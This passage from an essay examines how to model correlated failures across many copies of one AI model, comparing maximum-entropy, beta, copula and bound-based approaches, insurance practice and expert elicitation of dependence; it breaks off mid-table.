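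The same is true of Masterton's more general proposal. *Invariant Equivocation* contrasts Williamson, who maximises the entropy of the belief function itself, with Masterton, who maximises the entropy of a density over possible probability functions and then takes the average. With no evidence, Masterton's density treats all joint distributions alike. By symmetry, its average gives every pattern of failures the same probability, so the copies are again independent.

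### Patterns, counts and rates when the mean is 1%

The difference remains when the analyst fixes the mean. With 10 expected failures among the 1,000 copies, entropy over patterns and entropy over K give the two distributions described in the previous section. If she instead maximises entropy over p, she gets a density proportional to exp(−100p). Its variance is about 0.0001, and dividing that by m(1 − m) gives a correlation of about 0.01.

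| | Entropy over patterns | Entropy over K | Entropy over p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of K | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of K | 3.1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| P(K = 0), no copy fails | 0.00004 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Failure correlation, ρ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability for the next copy after one failure | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Probability for the last copy after 999 failures | 1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| P(K > 500), mass failure | below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰ | about 10⁻²¹ | about 10⁻²¹ |

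The last two columns agree because averaging binomial distributions over this density gives almost exactly the maximum-entropy distribution over K. The first column differs from them in every row except the mean. The chance of a week without failures is more than 2,000 times higher in the last two columns than in the first, although the analyst used the same rule and the same information each time.

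Measured over patterns of which copies fail, the independent distribution has 80.8 bits of entropy and the distribution that maximises entropy over K, the number of failures, has 76.2. Measured over K, the independent distribution has less entropy, at 3.7 bits compared with 4.8. We therefore can't use entropy to decide which distribution is less committed without first choosing what to measure it over.

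Maximising entropy over p also requires choosing a scale, because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the scale used. Statisticians sometimes replace p with the arcsine of its square root, since the precision of an estimate is then about the same at every rate. Maximising entropy on that scale, with the mean still at 1%, gives a ρ of about 0.02 and a 22% chance of no failures. On the log-odds scale, entropy has no maximum, because one can always increase it by including even lower failure rates.

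This is awkward for a method that is supposed to be objective. Lopez-Wild's *Testing for Priors* quotes Jaynes's criterion that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. The analyst has the same information about the copies in all three columns, so a defender of maximum entropy can satisfy the criterion only by counting the choice of outcomes as part of that information.

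Williamson takes roughly this view. He acknowledges the objection that the choice of basic outcomes is arbitrary, and answers that they should be the possibilities one's language can express. He argues that languages carry implicit evidence about the world because they evolve to represent it efficiently. He also cites a theorem that two languages with different predicates agree, under certain conditions, on inferences that both can express. But this does not help with the choice between patterns and counts. A language that names each copy and a dashboard that shows only the total can both express "no copy failed", but maximum entropy gives that statement a probability of 0.00004 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

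Even the priors that allow learning assign almost no probability to mass failure here, because they put almost no weight on high failure rates. An analyst who maximizes entropy over K would learn a great deal from seeing 500 failures, but she would never have prepared for them.

### Are copies separate systems?

The best-known argument for maximising entropy over patterns comes from John Shore and Rodney Johnson, who derived the method from a few consistency requirements in 1980. One requirement is that, given independent information about each of two independent systems, working out a distribution for each and multiplying them should give the same result as working out a single joint distribution for both.

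Maximising entropy over K violates this requirement. If the analyst divides the 1,000 copies into two halves with five expected failures each and treats the halves separately, each half has a 1/6 chance of no failures. Multiplying these gives a 2.8% chance that neither half has any. If the analyst treats all 1,000 copies together, the chance is 9%. Maximising entropy over patterns gives 0.004% both ways.

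The discrepancy would be a real fault for two unrelated systems, such as a language model and a water pump. A rule should not link their failure rates merely because an analyst considers them together. But the two halves of the deployment have the same weights, so an audit that finds a flaw in one half has also found it in the other. Shore and Johnson's requirement is reasonable when the analyst has separate information about separate systems, but that premise is doubtful for copies of one model. Applying the requirement anyway would assume the independence that the argument is supposed to support.

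Williamson (2023) also gives a loss-based argument that does not require the copies to be separate. He lists five conditions on the loss that a forecaster should expect when she knows nothing about the decisions ahead. One is that losses add up across questions that are independent under her beliefs. Together, the conditions imply that the loss is proportional to minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. He then cites a theorem that, for a broad class of constraints, the maximum-entropy distribution minimizes worst-case expected loss.

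In the running example, the independent forecast has an expected loss of 80.8 bits under every joint distribution with a mean of 10. To show what this guarantee is worth, the table compares the independent forecast with the one that maximises entropy over K.

| How the copies actually fail | Loss of the independent forecast | Loss of the forecast from entropy over K |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 80.8 bits | 81.9 bits |
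| Always exactly ten of them | 80.8 bits | 82.6 bits |
| All together, in 1% of weeks | 80.8 bits | 4.8 bits |

The independence forecast has the better worst case by 1.8 bits, but it loses 76 bits if a single flaw decides whether all the copies fail. An analyst who thinks there is even a modest chance of such a flaw would expect to do better with the other forecast.

The guarantee also depends on scoring the forecaster on exactly which copies fail. A company that needs staff to take over from failed copies cares mainly about K, the number that fail. If it scores forecasts of K instead, then by the same theorem the forecaster should maximise entropy over K. The argument from losses therefore doesn't determine which set of outcomes to maximise entropy over.

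### Evidence of a connection as a constraint

Williamson (2011), in *An Objective Bayesian Account of Confirmation*, argues that Carnap should not have stopped giving patterns equal weight. He holds that only this measure correctly captures how far one statement partially entails another, and that learning from experience should enter at a different step.

Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, describes this step. The analyst first uses ordinary statistics to turn a sample into a confidence interval for the failure rate, at a confidence level that depends on how costly a mistake would be. She then adopts a belief inside that interval and as close to 1/2 as the interval allows. If 999 copies have all failed, a 95% interval runs from 99.6% to 100%, so her probability for the last copy is 99.6%. She has learned from the sample because she maximised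 entropy again with a new constraint instead of conditioning her old prior. (The two methods can conflict, which is a separate difficulty.)

Williamson would also deny that maximum entropy requires treating copies of one model as independent. In the 2023 chapter he writes that it makes statements independent only "in the absence of any evidence linking them." He represents the statements as a network, with a link between any two that appear in the same premise. A premise about how a shared flaw would affect each copy links all the copies through that flaw, which gives the two-state prior again. On this view, an analyst who gets independence has left out what she knows about the shared weights.

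That is a fair description of her mistake, but the advice is hard to follow without a number. If she can say only that the correlation is not negative, maximum entropy still gives independence, which satisfies that constraint. If she says that ρ is between 0.05 and 0.5, it gives 0.05, because the weakest dependence leaves the most entropy. Giving an honest range therefore has the same effect as claiming its lowest value, which errs in the wrong direction for a safety assessment where the main fear is mass failure.

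Updating each copy's failure probability also does not make the remaining copies dependent on each other. Suppose the company tests 100 copies and two fail. A 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 7.0%, so Williamson's method gives each of the other 900 copies a failure probability of 7.0%. If the analyst adds no constraint that links them, those 900 are again independent, and she expects 63 ± 8 failures. The true rate might be 0.5% or 5%, but her joint distribution treats it as known to be 7.0%, just as her prior treated a different rate as known.

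Gerhard Schurz objects that inferring an interval from a sample relies on an unstated prior. If a coin lands heads 30 times in 100 tosses, Williamson's method suggests a bias of roughly 30%. Schurz thinks this is reasonable only for somebody who did not already expect the coin to be fair. Williamson replies that evidence of fairness should affect the inference, and that his approach needs no prior over the coin's bias. But he says exactly what to infer in such a case is an open question. A company usually faces this situation, because its records of earlier models conflict with its tests of the new one.

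### Whether independence expresses ignorance

An analyst who uses an independent prior with a 1% failure probability for each copy is certain that, if the deployment grew without limit, the share of copies that fail would approach exactly 1%. Lopez-Wild's discussion of priors explains this with coin tosses. If the tosses are independent and have a fixed bias, the strong law of large numbers gives a probability of 1 to sequences in which the frequency of heads settles at that bias. Jaynes called the maximum-entropy distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information," but the missing information here includes the long-run failure rate, and the independent prior fixes that rate at 1%.

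She cannot learn because she is already certain of the failure rate. In de Finetti's terms, she has put all her probability on p = 1%, and conditioning cannot move any of it to a rate that started with none. Even after 999 failures, she has to attribute them to extraordinarily bad luck. Someone who did not know the rate could explain them much more simply by concluding that it is high.

Ignorance about which copies will fail is not a reason to prefer independence, because every exchangeable prior expresses it. With equal weight on counts, or with the beta prior, all patterns with ten failures are also equally probable. Independence differs from these priors in its assumption about how many copies fail, and the analyst needs evidence for that assumption as much as for any other.

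Priors that allow learning also contain assumptions. Maximising entropy over K with a mean of 10 commits the analyst to a correlation of about 0.01, which she has no evidence for either. Yudkowsky points out that all learning from experience depends on prior assumptions. Good assumptions speed up learning, but bad ones can leave the analyst worse off than if she had learned nothing.

Philosophers disagree about whether a prior that prevents learning is irrational. *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively* (Pettigrew 2022) responds to Wayne Myrvold's objection that Pettigrew's earlier theory required such priors. Pettigrew concludes that rationality must permit them, however unwelcome the consequences, but that his revised theory no longer requires them. Subjective Bayesians go further and permit any coherent prior. Williamson objects that they can then tell people only that they will learn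 from experience if they happen to have started with a prior that allows it.

If Pettigrew is right, an analyst who assumes independence has not made a logical error. But she also can't defend the assumption as a requirement of rationality. She has to argue that these particular copies have nothing important in common, which is hard to do when they have the same weights.

Lopez-Wild suggests that people who cannot state a prior can often say which observations would surprise them, and that one can then look for priors that match those judgments. A prior that treats failures as independent assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ to all 1,000 copies failing in one week. An engineer who heard of such a failure would probably suspect a bad update within minutes, so independence never accurately described her beliefs.

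## How much the mean and the correlation leave open

An analyst could know the mean failure probability m and the failure correlation ρ exactly and still be wrong about the chance of mass failure by a factor of 20. Suppose m is 1% and ρ is 0.1. The beta prior with these values puts the chance of mass failure at about 0.005%, or roughly one week in 400 years. The pairwise maximum-entropy distribution with the same mean and correlation puts it at about 0.1%, or one week in 19 years.

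### The full range for a shared rate

If the copies share an unknown failure rate p, then m and ρ determine its mean, 0.01, and its variance, 0.00099. In a large deployment, mass failure requires p to be at least about one half, which is 0.49 above the mean. We can calculate the maximum probability of this from the mean and variance, without assuming a shape for the prior.

Let t be the distance above the mean, here 0.49, and let u be any positive number. The average of (p − m + u)² is Var(p) + u². Whenever p is at least m + t, the square is at least (t + u)², so its average is at least (t + u)² times the probability of that event. Therefore

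P(p ≥ m + t) ≤ [Var(p) + u²] / (t + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest when u = Var(p)/t, which gives Cantelli's inequality:

P(p ≥ m + t) ≤ Var(p) / [Var(p) + t²] = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.2401) = 0.41%

A prior with only two rates attains this limit. It makes p equal to 50% with probability 0.41% and 0.80% the rest of the time. (At a rate of exactly 50%, 1,000 copies produce more than 500 failures only about half the time. The worst shared-rate prior for this deployment therefore uses a rate of about 53%, and its chance of mass failure is 0.35%. The maximum approaches 0.41% as the deployment grows.)

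The chance can also be practically zero. If p is 10.9% with probability 9.2% and otherwise zero, the mean and variance are again 0.01 and 0.00099, but even a bad week has only about 109 failures.

The table compares these distributions for 1,000 copies, along with the Gaussian copula described below. They all have m = 1% and ρ = 0.1.

| | P(K = 0), no copy fails | P(three given copies all fail) | P(K > 500), mass failure |
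|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 0 or 10.9% | 0.91 | 0.012% | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| Beta prior | 0.65 | 0.021% | 0.005% |
| Gaussian copula | 0.47 | 0.027% | 0.03% |
| Pairwise maximum entropy | 0.0002 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| Rate of 0.8% or 53% | 0.0003 | 0.054% | 0.35% |

The last two rows would be hard to tell apart in practice. Both predict eight or nine failures in an ordinary week, and they differ only in how often a catastrophe occurs and whether it affects about half the copies or nearly all.

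### The Gaussian copula and the lesson of 2008

Banks face the same problem with loans, because they usually know much more about how often a single borrower defaults than about how often many default together. One common solution is the one-factor Gaussian copula, a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint distribution. Bhardwaj and colleagues call it the standard choice in reliability practice too.

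The model gives each copy a hidden score:

Xᵢ = √r · Z + √(1 − r) · εᵢ

Z is a factor common to all the copies, and εᵢ is specific to copy i. Z and the εᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In credit risk, Z represents the state of the economy and Xᵢ the financial health of borrower i. A copy fails if its score Xᵢ falls below Φ⁻¹(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so each copy fails with probability m. The number r is the correlation between two copies' hidden scores, which is usually much higher than the correlation ρ between the failures themselves.

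Once Z has a definite value, the failures are independent and all have the same probability:

p(Z) = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(m) − √r · Z] / √(1 − r) )

The copula is therefore another mixture over a shared rate, with a different shape from the beta prior. In a large deployment, the failing share is almost equal to p(Z), which rises as Z falls. The share exceeds a level x whenever Z is low enough, so

P(share > x) = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(m) − √(1 − r) · Φ⁻¹(x)] / √r )

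For the running example, r must be about 0.456 to produce a failure correlation of 0.1. When x is one half, Φ⁻¹(x) is zero, and the formula reduces to Φ(−2.326/0.675) = Φ(−3.44), or about 0.029%. This probability is six times the beta prior's figure and less than a third of the pairwise distribution's.

The chance of mass failure is very sensitive to r. If r were 0.2 (a ρ of about 0.024), the chance would be one in ten million instead of one in 3,500. The upper limit from Cantelli's inequality would fall much less, from 0.41% to 0.10%. An analyst who underestimates the correlation and trusts the copula's shape can therefore get this chance wrong by several orders of magnitude.

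The copula also makes very rare failures almost independent. With r at 0.456 and m at 1%, one copy's failure raises another's failure probability to 10.9%. With the same r and m at 0.01%, it raises that probability to only 1.6%. Under the beta-factor model with β = 0.1, the probability that a second copy fails given that the first has failed stays near 10% however rare failures become, because a tenth of failures still come from a cause that disables every copy.

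Before 2008, banks and rating agencies used this copula to value collateralised debt obligations, which divide the income from a pool of loans or mortgage bonds into layers. The safest layer loses money only if a large share of the pool defaults, so its value depends mostly on the part of the distribution that m and ρ do not determine. When house prices fell across the United States, defaults rose together, and many top-rated layers lost money. The copula was one cause, and another was that analysts had estimated default rates and correlations from years of rising house prices. The crisis showed that a model can look adequate for ordinary losses but badly understate extreme joint ones, and that the error can stay hidden until such losses occur.

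### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Suppose the analyst knows only that each copy fails with probability 1%, and will not assume a correlation, a shared rate or even exchangeability. She can still bound some joint probabilities. All the copies can fail only if copy 1 fails, so P(all fail) is at most 1%, and it can be zero. At least one copy fails whenever copy 1 does, so P(at least one fails) is at least 1%. Its only upper limit is 100%, because the individual probabilities add up to 10 and so their sum gives no tighter bound.

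0 ≤ P(all 1,000 fail) ≤ 1%

1% ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ 100%

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and two earlier examples attain them. Both probabilities are 1% in the single-flaw case, and they are 0% and 100% in the case with ten corrupted requests. Tightening the bounds requires more information.

Mass failure has a similar bound. The mean of K is 10, and a week with mass failure has at least 501 failures, so such weeks can make up at most 10/501 of all weeks, or 2.0%. If ρ is also known to be 0.1, this ceiling falls to 0.41%, which still leaves a wide range.

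The bounds are often useless to an operator who needs a guarantee that everything works. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the lower bound on the probability that all n components succeed is zero whenever their average reliability is at most 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 75% for four components and 99.9% for 1,000 copies, so the bound is zero for 1,000 copies that each succeed 99% of the time.

### Narrowing the bounds with measured co-failures

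Measuring how often small groups fail together narrows the range without requiring a model of dependence. For example, let a be the probability that all three copies that check payments fail. If m is 1%, a lies between 0 and 1%. Suppose a company measures that any two of them fail together 0.109% of the time, which corresponds to ρ = 0.1. The probability that two given copies fail while the third succeeds is 0.109% − a. This cannot be negative, so a is at most 0.109%, about a ninth of the previous limit.

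With more components, linear programming does this by finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of all the patterns of success and failure, which must be non-negative, add up to one and reproduce the measured frequencies. The program finds the lowest value of the probability of interest across all joint distributions that meet these conditions. That minimum is a valid lower bound however the components depend on each other, and it is the highest one the measurements support.

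Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to 717 missions in which four copies of one model each did the same task. There are 16 possible patterns of success and failure across the four copies. The researchers first constrained ten frequencies, which were each copy's success rate and the rate at which each pair succeeded together. They then added the four rates at which each set of three copies succeeded together. If the measured rates were exactly right, the first ten would put the probability that all four copies succeed between 50.8% and 55.7%, and adding the other four would narrow that interval by 85.7%, to between 52.7% and 53.4%.

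A finite sample only estimates the rates, so Bhardwaj and colleagues put a confidence interval around each one, making the intervals wide enough that there was at least a 95% chance that every interval contained the true rate. This made the certified floor much lower, at 0.2455 with ten constraints and 0.4116 with fourteen. Most of the gap between these floors and the observed success rate of 0.533 comes from sampling error, not from unknown dependence.

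In this dataset all four copies worked on every mission, so one could count how often all of them succeeded. That count gives a lower confidence limit of about 50%, which is higher than either floor. Linear programming is more useful when a company has tested pairs and triples but never the whole system. Even then, the floor holds only if the missions are independent draws from the same source, and it applies only to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents in the test.

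The number of patterns also doubles with each additional component. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider the calculation to take little computation for up to eight components, but it is infeasible for 1,000. If the copies are exchangeable, the program needs only the distribution of K. With m = 1% and ρ = 0.1 as constraints, it bounds the probability of mass failure between 0 and 0.41%. At the upper bound, exactly 501 copies fail in 0.41% of weeks, and seven or eight fail in the others.

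### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

A more familiar approach is to fit a Gaussian copula to the data and report a confidence interval for whatever it predicts. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. If the true joint distribution does not have the copula's shape, the fitted model's prediction has an error that does not depend on the sample size, but the margin for sampling error shrinks inversely with the square root of the sample size. So if the model overstates reliability, its lower confidence limit eventually rises above the true reliability and stays there.

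Their example has three components that each succeed 60% of the time, with each pair succeeding together 46.5% of the time. A Gaussian copula with these values predicts that all three succeed 39.2% of the time. Another joint distribution, in which no component ever succeeds alone, has the same individual and pair probabilities, but all three succeed only 33.0% of the time. No amount of data on single components and pairs can distinguish the two distributions.

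Bhardwaj and colleagues then simulated 200 datasets of each size from the second distribution and fitted the copula to each. A 95% lower confidence limit should be below the true value in at least 95% of datasets.

| Missions per dataset | Copula is wrong | Copula is right | Linear-programming floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% | 100% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% | 100% |
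| 2,000 | 1% | 94% | 100% |

Each figure is the share of datasets in which the limit was below the true reliability. The middle column comes from a control in which the data did follow a Gaussian copula. An earlier version of the preprint also reported a collapse in this control, which the researchers corrected because a model with the right shape should not fail this way.

Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians already know the general phenomenon as misspecification bias. They also deliberately chose the worst distribution compatible with the data as their second one, so a real deployment might be closer to the copula. But the running example has the same weakness. A million weeks of data on pairs of copies would determine m and ρ very precisely, and the beta prior and the Gaussian copula would both still fit. Each would give a precise figure for mass failure, but the two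 figures would differ by a factor of six. Only data on larger groups could show which is better.

### Keeping a set of distributions

If many distributions fit what the analyst knows, she can keep them all instead of choosing one. Each event then has a lower and an upper probability, the smallest and largest values that any distribution in the set gives it. For mass failure, with m = 1% and ρ = 0.1, these are 0 and 0.41%.

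Lohn recommends reporting uncertainty about AI catastrophes in a related form, as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A forecaster who says 25% could mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), with no ignorance at all, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), where the little evidence she has is split one to three. Lohn argues that policymakers should treat these very differently, although the probability is the same. For mass failure, the analyst's three numbers would be 0, 0.9959 and 0.0041. (Lohn warns that such numbers are not always bounds on a probability, especially when they combine experts who contradict each other, but here they are.)

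The main advantage of using a set of distributions is that it shows which conclusions depend on the analyst's choice of shape. Every distribution with m = 1% and ρ = 0.1 gives the same average number of failures and the same probability that two given copies fail together, so she can report those with confidence. She cannot report a single probability of mass failure without defending an additional assumption.

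However, a set of distributions is not always enough for her to make a decision. Suppose mass failure would cost $10 million, and a backup system that prevents the loss costs $5,000 a week. The expected weekly loss is about $500 under the beta prior, $2,900 under the Gaussian copula and $10,000 under the pairwise distribution, so the backup is worth buying only under the pairwise distribution. She could buy the backup on the basis of the worst distribution in the set, but a company that treated all its risks this way would spend heavily on ones that are probably tiny.

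Defenders of single probabilities add that someone who uses a set of probabilities can miss a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet costs $20 and pays $10,000 if there is a mass failure. Its expected value is between −$20 and $21, so she may reasonably decline it. A second bet costs $9,975 and pays $10,000 if there is no mass failure. Its expected value is between −$16 and $25, so she may decline that too. Together the bets cost $9,995 and are certain to pay $10,000. She can avoid the mistake by evaluating the bets together, but only if she knows that both are available.

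A wide set of priors can also make evidence uninformative. If ten particular copies all fail, the predicted probability that an eleventh will fail is 53% under the beta prior, but it ranges from 10.9% to nearly 100% across all shared-rate priors with m = 1% and ρ = 0.1. The analyst can narrow this range only by excluding some priors in advance, which again requires judgement about their shape. Sets therefore work best as a check on a single prior. If every distribution she considers reasonable leads to the same decision, her choice among them doesn't matter; otherwise, she knows which assumption to investigate.

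### What insurers do about it

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 weekly policies, each paying $1 million if the policyholder's copy fails. Expected claims are $10 million a week under any joint distribution with m = 1%, but the amount the insurer must hold to pay every claim in 999 weeks out of 1,000 varies enormously between distributions.

| Distribution | Money needed |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | $21 million |
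| Rate of 0 or 10.9% | about $130 million |
| Beta prior | about $320 million |
| Gaussian copula | about $370 million |
| Rate of 0.9% or 100% | $1 billion |

Every row except the first has a correlation of 0.1. In the last row, the rate is 100% with a probability just over 0.1%, so the insurer must be able to pay on every policy. Selling more policies does not help much, because with a correlation of 0.1 the standard deviation of total claims remains more than three times the mean for any number of policies. If failures were independent, it would fall from 31% of the mean for 1,000 policies to 3% for 100,000.

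In the insurance industry, accumulation means that one event causes losses under many policies at once. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings, and identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause accumulation losses across lines of insurance. The reinsurer Swiss Re has warned that a single outage of shared infrastructure could bring simultaneous claims from otherwise unrelated customers in several lines of business, according to cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI*. An insurer that estimates a separate correlation for each line would miss this dependence between lines.

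In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on hidden connections between AI systems. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) summarises its main finding, which is that seemingly independent AI systems can share underlying weaknesses, so failures could spread across many businesses and whole industries. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* describes the report's two mechanisms, concentration and correlation. Concentration arises when many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation, as the report uses the word, arises when systems from different providers fail in similar ways because they rely on similar data, architectures or decision rules. Correlated failures of this kind may show up only as similar complaints and lawsuits at companies with no obvious connection, rather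 than as a single outage.

The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and Zurich commissioned it, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. It is therefore good evidence of what worries an insurer, but it does not measure how often systems fail together. Experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues provide some independent support, because models from two vendors still shared most of their failures on the same missions.

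Many insurers have responded by limiting what they could lose instead of estimating the joint distribution. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers cover for errors by AI models up to $50 million. Twenty policies with that limit can cost an insurer at most $1 billion, however strongly the failures depend on each other. Other insurers exclude AI altogether. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

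These exclusions do not prove that insurers expect mass failures. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at St. Gallen, also considers losses hard to insure when responsibility is unclear or historical data is scarce, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. But the size of a single loss does not seem to be the main obstacle. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports an estimate by Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They cannot price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

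## Eliciting beliefs about joint failure

A company that runs 1,000 copies of a model needs to estimate how often they fail together, whereas an insurer can cap its losses without that estimate. The company has little data before launch, but it can ask its engineers. Elicitation means questioning experts in a structured way to turn what they know into probabilities. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews how analysts do this for quantities that depend on each other. The review found extensive guidance on eliciting a single quantity but very little on eliciting dependence.

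### Questions for an engineer

Suppose an analyst interviews an engineer who knows the model well. They first agree on what counts as a failure, the time window and which copies to consider. In this example, a copy fails if it sends confidential data to an outsider in the first week after launch. They also agree on who runs the copies, because an engineer who pictures one company with a single set of instructions should expect more joint failures than one who pictures ten companies.

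The analyst then asks the engineer for m. People often find frequencies easier to think about than probabilities, but the question has to specify what to count. The analyst asks, "Imagine 100,000 launches of models that look exactly like this one, given what you know today. In how many does copy 1 fail?" Some of these imagined models have hidden flaws and others don't, so the engineer's answer includes her uncertainty about flaws. She says 1,000, which makes m 1%. If the analyst had asked "How many of the 1,000 copies will fail?", she might have given a best guess that ignored unlikely flaws.

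Next comes c, the probability that a second copy fails given that the first one has. "Suppose you learn that copy 1 failed, and nothing else. What is the probability that copy 2 failed in the same week?" The words "and nothing else" matter. If the engineer imagines that she has also read an incident report blaming something peculiar to copy 1, she will answer 1%. Rearranging the earlier formula for what one failure reveals about another copy gives

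ρ = (c − m) / (1 − m)

If she answers 10.9%, ρ is (0.109 − 0.01)/0.99, or 0.1. The analyst can show her what the two answers mean for the 100,000 launches:

| | Copy 2 fails | Copy 2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 fails | 109 | 891 |
| Copy 1 succeeds | 891 | 98,109 |

Werner and colleagues describe an experiment in which people often gave contradictory conditional probabilities but did much better with a table of this kind.

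Since m and c are consistent with any chance of mass failure from 0 to 0.41%, the analyst also asks the engineer directly, "In how many of the 100,000 launches do more than 500 copies fail?" She then fits a distribution to the three answers, shows the engineer what it implies for K, the number of failures, and lets the engineer revise her answers.

Simulated weeks are a good way to show how copies' failures are correlated. In *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer found that people choosing investments ignored the correlation between assets when they read a description of the probabilities, but took it into account when they drew sample outcomes themselves. However, if mass failure has a probability of 0.1%, there is a 95% chance that 50 simulated weeks will include no mass failure. The analyst therefore also has to state the rare outcomes in words, such as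 "in one launch out of 1,000, about 900 copies fail."

*Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* (Zondervan-Zwijnenburg et al., 2017) describes a similar cycle of answers, feedback and revision. Four behavioural scientists estimated the correlation between cognitive potential and school performance among pupils at a Dutch special school. Each expert placed 20 stickers, each worth 5% probability, along a scale from −1 to 1. They then answered a differently worded question about pairs of pupils. The facilitator converted those answers into correlations, and the experts could move their stickers. The session took 40 minutes and the results were promising, though four people are a very small sample. Stickers worth 5% would also be far too coarse to represent the probability of mass failure, so an analyst would need a second sheet on which all 20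 stickers represent the worst 1% of launches.

### Repairing answers that conflict

Suppose the engineer instead gives m = 1%, c = 5% and a 0.5% chance of mass failure. No joint distribution fits all three answers, though each looks reasonable by itself. When more than half of the copies fail, any two given copies have at least a 25% chance of both failing. Mass failure alone therefore implies that both fail with probability at least 0.5% × 25% = 0.125%, but her first two answers imply a total probability of only 1% × 5% = 0.05%.

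It is better to ask the engineer what a mass failure would look like than to have a computer find the nearest coherent numbers, which she might not believe. She describes a faulty update that makes 90% of the copies fail. If that happened in 0.5% of weeks, faulty updates would give each copy a 0.45% chance of failing, nearly half of its 1% total. On learning that copy 1 had failed, she would have to put the chance of a faulty update at 45% and the chance that copy 2 had also failed at about 41%.

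She sees that she said 5% because she was imagining an ordinary failure. But she doesn't believe that nearly half of all failures come from faulty updates either, so she lowers the chance of mass failure to 0.1%. With m still at 1%, c is now 8.9%, which she accepts.

The analyst shows the engineer the implied distribution of K. In 999 weeks out of 1,000, about 9 ± 3 copies fail, and the probability of a week without failures is only 0.0001. The engineer objects that the first week has perhaps one chance in ten of passing without failures, because she is unsure how reliable the model is even without a faulty update. The analyst, who had treated the ordinary failure rate as known, replaces it with a beta prior that has almost the same mean, Beta(1, 109). The probability of a week without failures rises to about 0.10, but c rises only from 8.9% to 9.7%, so the analyst could hardly have found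 the mistake by asking about two copies.

### Asking for a correlation or a conditional probability

Experiments suggest the simpler approach of asking for the correlation itself. In two experiments, *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking. Direct estimates of the correlation were the most accurate, varied less than correlations calculated from other answers, and did not tend to contradict each other. Participants also found them easier. Training and experience with the variables helped somewhat, and averaging one person's answers to several kinds of question could improve accuracy.

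According to Werner and colleagues, business students with basic statistical training judged pairs of quantities, such as height and weight or the returns of a stock and an index. Conditional probabilities came fourth out of six for accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Joint probabilities, such as the chance that two quantities are both low, were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations.

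*Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) describes a smaller study in which even the best method left large errors. The study asked 58 business students about three pairs of monthly financial returns, whose correlations were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. The average error was about 0.25 whether the students estimated the correlation directly or answered one of two indirect questions. It was more than 0.3 for the most weakly correlated pair, which is the most relevant to a ρ of 0.1.

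Clemen and Reilly found that errors of this size often mattered little in an example decision about buying an aircraft. They shifted the correlations between its four uncertain quantities by 0.25 in various combinations, and in half of the cases the standard deviation of the profit stayed within 13% of its original value. But with 1,000 copies, raising ρ from 0 to 0.25 multiplies the standard deviation of K by 16.

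The advantage of direct estimates also seems unlikely to carry over to rare yes-or-no failures. People often see quantities such as heights or stock prices vary together, but few have any feeling for the correlation between two events that each happen 1% of the time. For such events, a ρ of 0.1 sounds weak but makes the second failure about 11 times as likely once the first has happened. An engineer who says "0.1" may also mean the correlation between the hidden scores in a Gaussian copula, which would make ρ only about 0.009 and c about 1.9% instead of 10.9%. Asking for c avoids this ambiguity, so it is probably the better main question, with the implied ρ as a check.

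Werner and colleagues found the wider evidence conflicting. Some researchers consider direct estimates of correlation unreliable even when they come from trained statisticians. In a study that asked 14 experts about air pollution, direct estimates were more accurate on one measure and conditional probabilities on another. Werner and colleagues also collected 53 case studies from real risk and decision analyses. Conditional probabilities were popular in these despite their poor results in the experiments, often because the analysts' models needed them as inputs.

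Asking how likely both copies are to fail can also produce too high an answer, because people often overestimate the probability that two events both happen (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013, *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*). If each copy has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01%. An engineer who believes the failures are independent but answers 0.05%, because 0.01% seems too small, has accidentally implied a ρ of 0.04.

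Verbal scales avoid numbers, but someone still has to translate the words. Werner and colleagues describe one from a 1983 method for analysing human error in which the analyst chooses between five levels of dependence. With m at 1%, the method's formula gives the following values of c, and converting them shows that each word stands for a fixed correlation:

| Level of dependence | c | ρ |
|---|---|---|
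| Zero | 1% | 0 |
| Low | 6.0% | 0.05 |
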